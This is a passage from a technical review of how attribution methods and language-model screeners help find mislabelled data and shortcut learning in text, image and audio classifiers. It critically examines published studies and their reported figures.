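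Two of the researchers re-labelled the disputed examples without seeing the original labels or the models' answers. They agreed with each other 75.7% of the time at first and 93.2% after discussion, so some of the new labels are also uncertain. By their count, 6.2% to 21.2% of the original labels were wrong. Dividing these rates by the rates of disagreement shows that 28% to 62% of the disagreements were label errors. When the models were more than 95% confident, the share was over two-thirds. Nahum and colleagues did not re-label examples where the models agreed with the original label, so they could not count the errors that the models missed.

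More recent studies use newer models or larger samples, but few measure precision as directly. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), language models recalculated the answers to 1,047 medical calculations and reached a large enough majority on 887. Of those, 220 differed from the recorded answer by more than 5%, and the models judged that another 66 had no valid answer. This gives an error rate of at least 27.3%, close to the 26.6% from an earlier audit of the same benchmark. The match is only weak support for the individual flags, because two audits can find similar error rates while flagging different labels.

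*EVADE* (2025) had language models write reasons for the possible labels of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. The models tended to find a reason for every label, so a fluent argument for changing a label is weak evidence that the original label is wrong. *EVADE* then scored the reasons, but with no minimum score, precision against human validation was only about 0.5. Raising the minimum reduced the share of valid labels kept.

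*SynthAVE* (2026) reports the highest precision. In that study, a group of language models checked 12,726 machine-made product labels. Reportedly, 98.0% of their flags were right and they caught 95.2% of the bad labels. These figures are hard to reconcile with others from the same study. The models corrected 786 of 946 errors, leaving 160, but the reported accuracy afterwards was 95.0%, or about 636 errors. The models must therefore have changed about 476 correct labels to wrong ones, but the reported precision implies only about 18 false flags. The study also treated some labels as correct by construction when counting the initial errors.

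Statistical patterns can reveal labelling errors without a language model reading any labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) adapts a technique from educational testing that compares how test-takers, here language models, answer the same questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Checking the unflagged questions too makes this better evidence than a precision figure alone, but both figures include subjective questions, which are not necessarily mislabelled.

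*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026), an audit of emotion labels, probably has the most useful design for a screener. The researchers gave gpt-5.6-sol 180 suspicious items and 60 unsuspicious ones. It received the text, the assigned labels and the list of possible labels, but not the predictions or the scores that had made an item suspicious. Its verdict could therefore count as a second opinion, whereas a screener that also sees the predictions and scores may be influenced by the classifier.

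### What attributions add

People reading attributions did find wrong labels in a study of incident reports about medical devices. Luschi, Nesi and Iadanza (2023), in *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, trained a classifier to recognise reports of problems with health information technology, such as software faults. On 741 test reports it made four errors, all of them reports that it called technology-related although the label said otherwise. The researchers examined each one with LIME:

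| Words with high scores | The researchers' verdict |
|---|---|
| "handpiece" | Classifier wrong |
| "images", "system" | Label wrong: a communication error had mixed up images |
| "machine", "images", "ultrasound" | Label wrong: the system froze before an exercise test |
| "numbers", "34", "various" | Classifier wrong: the report was about a medication cassette |

Two of the four apparent errors were therefore label errors, but four is a tiny sample, and the researchers mention no independent check of their verdicts. Mistakes were also likely among the reports labelled unrelated. Experts had marked 1,857 reports as technology-related, and the other 513,183 from the same period counted as unrelated. Luschi and colleagues drew their unrelated examples from that remainder, so any related report the experts had overlooked could end up among them.

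LIME's contribution varied across the four cases. As with the film reviews, reading the text was enough to judge the two doubtful labels, and the scores only confirmed that the classifier had used sensible words. In the "handpiece" case, the text shows that the classifier was wrong but not why. The scores highlighted a word that, according to the researchers, the classifier had learned to associate with technology problems. The researchers don't report deleting the word and rerunning the classifier.

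When the classifier and the label disagree, this suggests checking the label first if the high-scoring words make sense, and the classifier first if they don't. Nobody seems to have tested that rule, and an experiment with images gives some reason to doubt it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a classifier to tell birds from dogs after swapping 10% of the training labels. They compared its heatmaps for a mislabelled image with those from a classifier trained on the same image with the right label. Similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical, across all the attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP. People in the same study correctly rejected the classifier trained on swapped labels, but overwhelmingly because of its predictions and not the heatmaps.

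The experiment doesn't rule out that attributions could help identify wrong labels in text. A heatmap can highlight the same bird whether the classifier has learned to call it a bird or a dog, while signed word scores show which label each word supports. The studies also differ in that Adebayo and colleagues examined labels the classifier had trained on, while Luschi and colleagues examined labels in a separate test set.

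Attributions may be more useful when the relevant passage is hard to find, which is not the case in a film review of a few hundred words. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) scores passages from a large collection by how much they contribute to a language model's answer. The researchers used high scores to find passages about what grasshoppers eat that the dataset had wrongly marked as irrelevant.

Some methods that find wrong labels also use Shapley values, but they score whole training examples rather than individual words. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) scores each example by how much it helps or harms the classifier's predictions, and those with the lowest scores are suspected of being mislabelled. Good results for such methods don't show whether scores for individual words help.

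No study appears to have measured whether word-level attributions help a screener find wrong labels. A simple way to test this would be to give one screener a set of records, half with attribution scores and half without, and check its flags against labels assigned by people who have seen neither the flags nor the original labels.

### The "Carrot Top" review

It can be hard to decide whether a flagged example is really mislabelled. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu, for example, believe that the 10/10 review of *Chairman of the Board*, a 1998 comedy starring the American prop comedian Carrot Top, is wrongly labelled "negative".

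Northcutt and colleagues explain that the labels in the IMDB collection come from the reviewers' own star ratings. Reviews that score a film 4 or below out of 10 are labelled negative, and those that score it 7 or above are labelled positive. If the collection followed this rule, the person who wrote "10/10" in a review labelled negative gave the film no more than four stars. In that case, the label is evidence of what the reviewer thought, and the obvious explanation is that the praise was a joke.

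The film's reputation makes this more likely. Rotten Tomatoes' *Chairman of the Board* page shows 11% approval from nine critics and 20% from audiences. Most user reviews on IMDb are scathing, and one is titled "like Raging Bull... but better". Dangerous Minds' *Bust-a-gut funny Amazon reviews of Carrot Top’s cinematic masterpiece* collects more mock praise, including a review written as if the film were a biography of Frank Sinatra. But one IMDb user, apparently sincerely, calls it probably the most underrated comedy of 1998, so the reviewer could still be a sincere fan who clicked the wrong star.

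Lungu and Trăușan-Matu do not report the reviewer's star rating, which would show whether the collection had followed its rule but not what the label should mean. If the label records the reviewer's opinion, "negative" is probably right and the classifier missed the sarcasm, but if it describes the literal wording, "positive" is right. Mechanical Turk workers who read only the text might well vote to change a label that had correctly recorded the reviewer's opinion.

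Attributions would not help here. "Masterpiece" and "10/10" would presumably get high positive scores whether or not the reviewer was joking, so an auditor following the sorting rule above would wrongly check the label first. A screener would do better with the labelling rule and some knowledge of the film.

The rule also casts doubt on the other published example of a wrong label, the *Buddy Faro* review labelled "positive", because the reviewer could easily have given the series seven stars or more. So both labels that Lungu and Trăușan-Matu present as mistakes are probably correct.

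## Sounds and images: finding shortcuts that recur across many explanations

A single explanation is poor evidence of a shortcut, although an auditor can usually investigate a wrong label by looking at one record. If the heatmap for a photograph of a horse is brightest in a corner, the attribution method may be at fault, or the corner may have mattered only in that photograph. If the method wrongly scores the background highest in one image out of ten, one heatmap that is brightest in the background is weak evidence, but 60 out of 100 would be almost impossible by chance.

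Examining many heatmaps protects only against random errors. If an attribution method highlights sharp edges regardless of what the classifier does, a thousand heatmaps will all contain the same mistake. In controlled tests, some methods also miss a planted shortcut altogether.

### Clustering heatmaps

The horse example comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, which compared a neural network with an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both had excellent test accuracy. For pictures of horses, the neural network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps were often brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag naming their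 source. Cutting out the tag greatly lowered this classifier's score for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that supposedly did arithmetic. In 1907 it turned out that he was reading his examiner's body language, and researchers now use his name for classifiers that give the right answer for the wrong reason.

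Finding the tag took people who were willing to look at individual heatmaps. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in the same work, automates part of the search. It starts from heatmaps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the classifier's output back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron's score is split among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

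$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the score of neuron $j$ and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to it. At the end every pixel has a score, and the scores add up to the output. SpRAy shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones with spectral clustering, a technique based on the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities. A large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups. A person then looks at a few groups instead of thousands of heatmaps.

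SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horse images into four groups: horses with riders, source tags in upright pictures, source tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. The source tags probably form two groups because SpRAy compares heatmaps by position.

The better argument for looking at many heatmaps at once comes from the neural network, which had seemed the sound one. The researchers had inspected its heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed a shortcut that SpRAy later revealed. For some aeroplane pictures, the network relied on the padding added at the borders to make images square. In aeroplane pictures this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

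Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet because the original procedure needed too much manual work for a collection with so many more images and classes. They also explain that an auditor can't simply test a whole classifier for its sensitivity to a concept, because somebody has to name the concept first, and nobody would have thought to name blue padding.

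Comparing heatmaps by position works badly when the shortcut appears in different places in different images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides each image into meaningful segments and records each segment's average score in a table, which can reveal shortcuts that vary in position or appear in only a small fraction of images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) keeps the position information but sorts the images into groups with similar patterns, since an average over the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. One classifier for blond hair was about 87% accurate overall but misclassified nine of the ten most typical images in one group. Nine of those ten showed men, and eight showed blond people. The auditor has to name the suspected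 attribute (here, gender) in advance, so the method is less suited to finding shortcuts that nobody suspects.

### From sound to words

Position is even less useful for sound, because a laugh can come at any moment in a recording. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, describe the important moments in words and look for words that recur. Their pipeline has six steps:

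1. Divide a clip into segments of 100 milliseconds, mask different selections of them with silence or noise, and record the classifier's output each time.
2. Train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict those outputs from the list of masked segments. Its importance values show which moments mattered.
3. Keep the top tenth of the clip by importance and silence the rest.
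4. Have six audio-language models, which take in sound and answer in text, describe what is left. Do this for 30 clips per class.
5. Give each model's captions to a text-only language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and have it extract five concepts for each class. A concept has to recur in several captions and be absent from the other classes, and the language model merges synonyms.
6. Accept a concept if at least three of the six audio models produced it or an equivalent.

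The first two steps are close to LIME, but with a random forest instead of a linear model. This difference matters for an audit because a random forest's importance values normally have no sign, so a sound that counts against "applause" can rank as high as one that counts in favour.

The explanation method comes from *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, which compared methods by how well their high scores matched the annotated times of the target sound. Some explanations matched almost perfectly. But this test is valid only if the classifier uses the target sound, and an auditor cannot assume that it does.

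Step 3 reduces a ten-second clip to about one second of sound, possibly in scattered pieces. Bolaños and colleagues tried six cut-offs with both kinds of masking, twelve settings in all, and based their main results on one of them. They don't explain the choice, so it is hard to know how much the results depend on it.

Step 5 requires each concept to be unique to its class. This rule removes uninformative descriptions such as "street noise", but it could also remove a real shortcut. If speech occurred with both cars and running water in the training data, a classifier might use it to tell those two classes from the rest, and the rule would drop "speech" from both lists.

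### Paired datasets

To test the pipeline, Bolaños and colleagues needed classifiers with known shortcuts. They took recordings from AudioSet Strong, which gives the exact times of each sound, and chose five target classes. Each target had a companion sound that often occurs with it, such as laughter with applause.

They built two datasets for each pair: a spurious one, in which every clip of the target also contains the companion, and a clean one, in which none does. The clips for the other four classes are the same in both and never contain the companion. Each class has 500 clips, 50 of them for testing. In total there were ten datasets and ten classifiers.

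A classifier trained on spurious data may not learn the shortcut, so the researchers counted it as learned only if recall was significantly lower on the clean test clips than on the spurious ones. Recall here is the average of two figures, the share of target clips the classifier recognised and the share of other clips it correctly excluded.

| Target and companion | Recall with companion | Recall without companion | Shortcut learned? |
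|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | yes |
| Bird and wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | yes |
| Car and male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | yes |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | yes |
| Dog and clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | no |

These figures understate the drop for the target class. The clips from the other classes are identical in both tests, so only the target class's score falls, and averaging it with the score for the other classes halves the drop. For liquids, the average fell by 0.268, so the share of liquid clips recognised fell by about 0.54, or 27 of the 50 test clips.

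The target clips with and without the companion sound are different recordings, and one set may be easier to classify. The comparison therefore does not quite isolate the companion's effect, although Bolaños and colleagues write that it does. The classifiers trained on clean data provide a check. The one for birds scored 0.845 on the windy clips and 0.762 on the others, although it could not have learned to associate wind with birds. The windy recordings therefore seem to be easier for some other reason, which could account for nearly half of the fall in the table. For applause, the clean-trained classifier did worse on clips with laughter (0.801 against 0.899), so the shortcut is probably stronger than it looks. Most of these figures have margins of about ±0.06, so neither correction is precise. The liquid result is the most reliable, since the clean-trained classifier scored 0.829 on both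 sets.

### The shortcuts it named

These are the concepts that at least three audio models agreed on, with the number of models in brackets:

| Target and companion | Classifier trained on clean data | Classifier trained on spurious data |
|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | Beep (4), Applause (3), Crowd Noise (3), Explosion (3) | Laughter (5), Applause (4) |
| Bird and wind | Bird Chirping (6) | Bird Chirping (4), Continuous Sound (3) |
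| Car and male speech | Car Engine (4), Vehicle Horn (3) | Male Speech (5), Car Engine (4) |
| Liquid and female speech | Water Flowing (5) | Speaking (4), Water Splashing (3) |
| Dog and clock | Dog Barking (6), Animal Sounds (3) | Dog Barking (6), Sneezing (4), Grunting (4), Whimpering (4) |

The pipeline named three of the four learned shortcuts, and none of the three appears in the list for the matching clean classifier. It described wind only as "Continuous Sound". Bolaños and colleagues argue that this label is still useful because an auditor can play the clips and identify the sound. That seems fair, though an auditor checking dozens of classes might well overlook such a vague phrase.

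Wind is also hard to isolate with an explanation based on time, because it can blow through a whole recording, including while the bird sings. Each 100-millisecond segment contains everything audible at that moment, so the random forest can show that a moment mattered, but not which of two simultaneous sounds was responsible. Laughter during applause poses the same problem.

For dogs and clocks, the pipeline correctly produced no concept related to clocks. The researchers report no false alarms, but they knew which shortcut to look for. Someone auditing the clean applause classifier without knowing this would get a list with "Beep" at the top and "Explosion" at the bottom, and would have reason to suspect both.

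Dense applause was mislabeled as "Explosion", and a small dog's high-pitched sounds as "Sneezing". The explanation for "Beep" is music, which can sound like a beep when the pipeline cuts it off abruptly, and 15 of the 30 applause clips had music-related tags. "Crowd Noise" was really present, since 21 of the 30 clips had crowd-related tags. Bolaños and colleagues count this as a strength, because the pipeline can find shortcuts that they had not planted. They tested whether the classifier relied on laughter by comparing clips with and without it, but they didn't run this test for crowd noise.

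The biggest gap is that the researchers do not report captioning whole clips, or randomly chosen segments, and running the rest of the pipeline unchanged. They would need this comparison to show that the attributions contribute something. Every applause clip in the spurious dataset contains laughter, so an audio model given the complete clips, without attributions, would probably mention laughter too. The dog result is some evidence that the attributions matter, because every spurious dog clip contains a clock and no clock appears in the list. But a ticking clock is quiet, and the audio models might have left it out anyway.

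### Agreement among models

The purpose of step 6 is to remove sounds that only one or two audio models imagined. This works well if the models make mistakes independently. If each of six models has a probability $p$ of making a particular mistake, the probability that at least three make it is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{6}\binom{6}{k}p^k(1-p)^{6-k}$$

which is only 1.6% for $p = 0.1$. But three of the six audio models (Audio Flamingo 3, Audio Flamingo Next and Music Flamingo) belong to one family. If those three always made the same mistakes, the figure would be about 10%, because a mistake by the family would be enough to pass the filter. Real models lie somewhere in between. Four of the six agreed on "Sneezing", so shared mistakes clearly do get through.

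Bolaños and colleagues take the strong agreement between the Flamingo and Qwen families as a sign that the concepts are real. They don't report which models voted for which concept, so a reader can't tell whether the three votes for "Explosion" came from more than one family.

They do report how each audio model did by itself. The last two columns below show how many of the five expected concepts each model found for each kind of classifier. For the spurious-trained classifiers, the expected concepts were the four shortcuts and the dog.

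| Audio model | Accepted concepts it contributed to (of 22) | Clean | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo Next | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi-Audio | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Music Flamingo | 14 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| All six, with three in agreement | – | 5 | 4 |

Audio Flamingo Next found all five expected concepts, including wind. No other model found wind, so the filter discarded it even though it was correct. The six models together did exactly as well as Qwen2.5-Omni alone, with six times the captioning work. The reason to use several is that an auditor of a new classifier doesn't know in advance which model will do best, and the weakest would have missed three of the five expected concepts. Requiring agreement should also reduce the number of invented sounds, but Bolaños and colleagues do not count how many each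 model produced by itself, so this benefit is unmeasured. An auditor could keep a second list of concepts that only one model produced, and check them if time allows.

The researchers expect the pipeline to improve as audio models do, but their own results are a reason for caution. For the spurious-trained classifiers, Qwen3-Omni found half as many of the expected concepts as the older Qwen2.5-Omni.

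Another weakness of the vote count is that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct both wrote the concepts in step 5 and decided in step 6 which of them meant the same thing. If it tends to treat loosely related sounds as one, it will merge them both when forming the concepts and when counting agreement, so the second step can't correct the first. Two of the six audio models also come from the Qwen family. The researchers mention no human check of the counts, although one would have been manageable because ten classifiers, six audio models and five concepts make 300 candidate concepts for the target classes.

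### Heatmaps and captions for images

In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) made the comparison for images that is missing for audio. They ran three existing methods for finding groups of images that a classifier gets wrong, first on whole images and then on images masked to leave only the bright parts of a heatmap. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer of a neural network to estimate which regions raised the score of a class.

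One of the three methods, Bias-to-Text, works in words. It captions the images, extracts keywords from the captions of misclassified ones, and ranks each keyword $k$ by

$$s(k) = \text{sim}(k, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(k, D_{\text{correct}})$$

where the two terms measure how similar the keyword is to the misclassified and the correctly classified images. A keyword that fits the mistakes much better than the successes may name the cause. The other two, DOMINO and FACTS, cluster numerical representations of the images. DOMINO then describes the clusters in words.

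Two of the datasets have well-known shortcuts. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. For each discovered group, the table gives the percentage of the top ten images that belonged to the problem group, first for whole images and then for masked ones.

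| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 90 → 92 | 87 → 90 |
| Bias-to-Text | 92 → 97 | 64 → 70 |
| FACTS | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

On three versions of a harder dataset, NICO++, the heatmaps improved FACTS by 4 to 6 points and DOMINO by less than 2. The heatmaps helped a little in most cases and never hurt, but the methods found most of the same things without them. Marani and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance.

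They also used the keywords to repair the CelebA classifier. Accuracy on the worst group was 47.0% with ordinary training, 87.8% after retraining with groups based on the Bias-to-Text keywords, and 91.0% with the heatmap version, so again most of the gain came without heatmaps.

All three methods depend on the classifier's mistakes, so they need correct labels and some images that break the pattern. If a dataset contained no blond men and no dark-haired women, a classifier that relied on gender could get every image right, leaving no errors to describe. SpRAy and the audio pipeline don't have this limitation, since they can start from correct predictions.

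Marani and colleagues point out that their approach cannot detect shortcuts that affect the whole image, such as differences in noise or brightness between cameras. These shortcuts have no particular region for a heatmap to highlight.

### Searching without any images

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, use neither heatmaps nor a dataset. Their method needs only the classifier's output probabilities, which is often all that a company selling access to a classifier provides. A language model writes a short description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier gives the picture a probability $s_t$ for the class under study. A program compares this with a moving average of earlier scores,

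$$T_t = s_t - \bar{s}_{t-1}$$

and converts the result into an instruction in words, for example to continue in the same direction with small changes. One language-model agent suggests an edit to the description, another carries it out, and the cycle repeats up to 1,000 times. The program also tests single words from high-scoring descriptions and keeps the five that produce the highest probabilities.

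For 30 ImageNet classes, Carnemolla and colleagues measured how similar the resulting words were to the class name. The average similarity was 0.64 for a ResNet50 and 0.49 for a vision transformer. Random words scored 0.03. CLIPDissect, which needs both the classifier's weights and a set of images, scored 0.77 for the ResNet50 and 0.27 for the vision transformer.

A high score on this test is not necessarily desirable in an audit. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that if a classifier relies on a shortcut, an accurate description of what it responds to should differ from the class name. For example, the ResNet50's "snorkel" class responded more to water, waves and sea animals than to snorkels.

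The test on Waterbirds is closer to an audit. The search started from "a picture of a bird", and whenever the classifier was confident about a generated picture, a vision-language model listed five visual details. The most frequent details included "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. The researchers then used such words to sort the training images into groups, a step that does need the images, and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training and 90.7% with Bias-to-Text. On CelebA, it was 90.01%, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training and 90.4% with Bias-to-Text.

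The search is slow, taking about 15 seconds per cycle on two H100 processors, or more than four hours for a class that uses all 1,000 cycles. It also works poorly when the classifier relies on something hard to put into words. For howler monkeys, which ImageNet often shows in front of dense foliage, changes to the description barely affected the probability, and the search went back and forth without settling.

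The image generator adds an uncertainty that heatmaps don't have. It learned from ordinary pictures, in which ducks swim on water and songbirds sit on branches, so it will often include water and branches whether or not the classifier uses them. Counting how often "branch" also appears in pictures that the classifier rejected would help to show whether the branches come from the classifier or the generator, but Carnemolla and colleagues do not report such a count.

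## Planted defects: do attributions show what is wrong with a classifier?

A screener can only flag what the attribution reveals, so it will miss a classifier's reliance on a hospital's name tag if the heatmap highlights something else. Researchers test for this by planting a known fault in a classifier, confirming that the fault changes the classifier's answers, and checking whether explanations expose it. Most of these experiments use images, and few include SHAP or LIME, so the results are only a rough guide for classifiers of film reviews or loan applications.

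### Tags, stripes and blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. The shortcuts they planted were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Their classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis in knee X-rays or distinguished ten dog breeds. The researchers paired each shortcut with a single class. In the bone-age task, for example, they put the tag on X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

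To confirm that a classifier had learned a shortcut, the researchers added it to images that the classifier had put in other classes and estimated the probability

$$P\bigl(f(x + c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

where $x + c$ is the image with the shortcut $c$ added and $j$ is the class that goes with it. They called a classifier faulty if this exceeded 0.85, and sound if it stayed below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

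All four attribution methods use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. The plain gradient method uses this value directly, and SmoothGrad averages it over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds it up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works backward through the network.

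The researchers used SSIM, a visual similarity index where 1 means identical, to compare heatmaps. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the bone-age results, with a range for the first three methods and a separate value for guided backpropagation (GBP). The "ideal" heatmap is bright only on the shortcut.

| Heatmaps compared | Tag | Tag, GBP | Blur | Blur, GBP |
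|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty classifier and ideal, shortcut in image | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Faulty and sound classifier, no shortcut in image | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Faulty and sound classifier, shortcut in image | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |
| Sound classifier and ideal, shortcut in image | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | – | – |

An auditor who suspects the tag can look at tagged images, where the heatmaps highlight it fairly well, as the first row shows. The heatmaps don't highlight the blur even when she knows about it.

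The second row represents an auditor who doesn't know about the shortcut and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods would not alert her. By their own rule of thumb, though, three of the four methods produced heatmaps for the faulty classifier that were only weakly similar to those for the sound one. Two sound classifiers trained from different random starts might differ just as much, but the published tables don't include that comparison. The conclusion is still reasonable in practice, because an auditor rarely has a sound version of the classifier for comparison.

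False alarms are a more serious problem for a screener. When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps highlighted it to some extent even for classifiers that ignored it. With the plain gradient on dog pictures, the sound classifier's heatmaps were closer to the ideal (0.76) than the faulty one's (0.71), so a screener would have had at least as much reason to flag the sound classifier.

The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. Its scores for ordinary concepts, such as finger joints, did not reveal a shortcut. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on one prediction. Tagged training images rose in the ranking, but an auditor has to start from a tagged image and notice what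 the top-ranked images have in common.

### What 200 users made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. These are the median ratings:

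| Explanation | Sound, not told | Sound, told | Faulty, not told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about possible shortcuts and had TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. Among people who had not been told about shortcuts, those with SmoothGrad or TCAV still rated it one point below the sound classifier, while those without explanations rated the two equally. But the lower rating was a median of 3, which is neutral and would hardly stop anyone from using the classifier.

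A bad explanation can also be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a user study that included a deliberately biased classifier of huskies and wolves. Participants who saw heatmaps with no information about the classifier predicted its decisions less well than those who saw no explanation.

### Twenty-four altered networks

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested a wider range of faults. They compared 24 altered versions of the image network ResNet-50 with 12 normal versions that differed only in their random seed. Ten of the altered networks had undergone drastic changes in training, such as heavy noise, adversarial distortions or unnatural textures. The other 14 had subtler faults:

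- six had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the classifier give a wrong answer;
- four had trained on images with the class number printed in a corner, which is a shortcut;
- three had never seen any image of one particular class;
- one had trained on photographs with blurred faces.

For each image, the researchers measured how far the altered network's heatmap was from the normal ones, relative to how far the normal ones were from each other:

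$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

Here $z$ is the altered network's heatmap, $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the heatmaps of the $n = 12$ normal networks, and $d$ is a distance that approximates how different two pictures look to people. A method detected an altered network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary images was higher than every normal network's. A harmless thirteenth network would score highest by chance roughly one time in 13.

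The published detection rates correspond to these counts:

| Method | Drastic change (10) | Backdoor (6) | Shortcut (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the outputs of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and Caricatures generates a picture of what a layer responds to. All five methods did best on the drastic changes. Most of these had also lowered test accuracy, so measuring accuracy would have caught them.

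Some of the counts depend on how distance is measured. Denain and Steinhardt measured it using another image network, and when they replaced that network with one of two alternatives, guided backpropagation detected one or five of the backdoored networks instead of four. They also point out that their test was easy, because real auditors don't have 12 near-identical sound networks.

In a second test, they mixed 40 ordinary images with 40 that set off the fault and checked whether the second group had higher anomaly scores. For backdoors, integrated gradients gave a random triggered image a higher score than a random ordinary one between 94% and 99% of the time. The same method had detected only one of the six backdoored networks when the auditor had only ordinary images, without the trigger. For the networks with a missing class, most results were close to chance even with images of that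 class.

### Heatmaps that follow the picture

These experiments are from 2022, and later work suggests that some apparent successes were partly luck. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures were partly covered by a translucent watermark. In the second, the watermark was on half of the dog pictures and half of the cat pictures. The third had no watermarks.

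The networks from the first version had learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks but 0.79 when watermarks were equally common on cats and dogs. The researchers ran five attribution methods on every network, including a SHAP variant and the layer-wise relevance propagation that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used on horse images. They measured how bright the watermarked area was relative to the whole heatmap. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in this relative brightness, while the watermark's association with a class in training explained at most 3%. The heatmaps highlighted watermarks even for networks that had never seen one in training, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

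This weakens the horse example but doesn't overturn it, because Lapuschkin and colleagues also confirmed the shortcut by removing and adding the source tag, which doesn't depend on a heatmap. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, which removes the sign of each score. Signed scores might have shown that the watermark pushed one network towards "dog" and pushed another in no consistent direction.

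Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, studied classifiers with no planted fault that sort silicon wafers by the pattern of their defective chips. Two of the networks, a ResNet18 and a DenseNet121, had the same balanced accuracy of about 0.901, but their Grad-CAM heatmaps hardly depended on the input. The ResNet18's heatmaps had a bright patch in the upper left corner for every kind of defect, and the DenseNet121's usually had one at the lower left or lower right. The correlation between heatmap and defect positions was 0.037 for the ResNet18 and 0.015 for the DenseNet121, which is indistinguishable from zero.

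Low resolution may be part of the reason. The wafer images are only 64 pixels wide, and standard versions of both networks reduce each one to a 2 × 2 grid by the layer that Grad-CAM uses.

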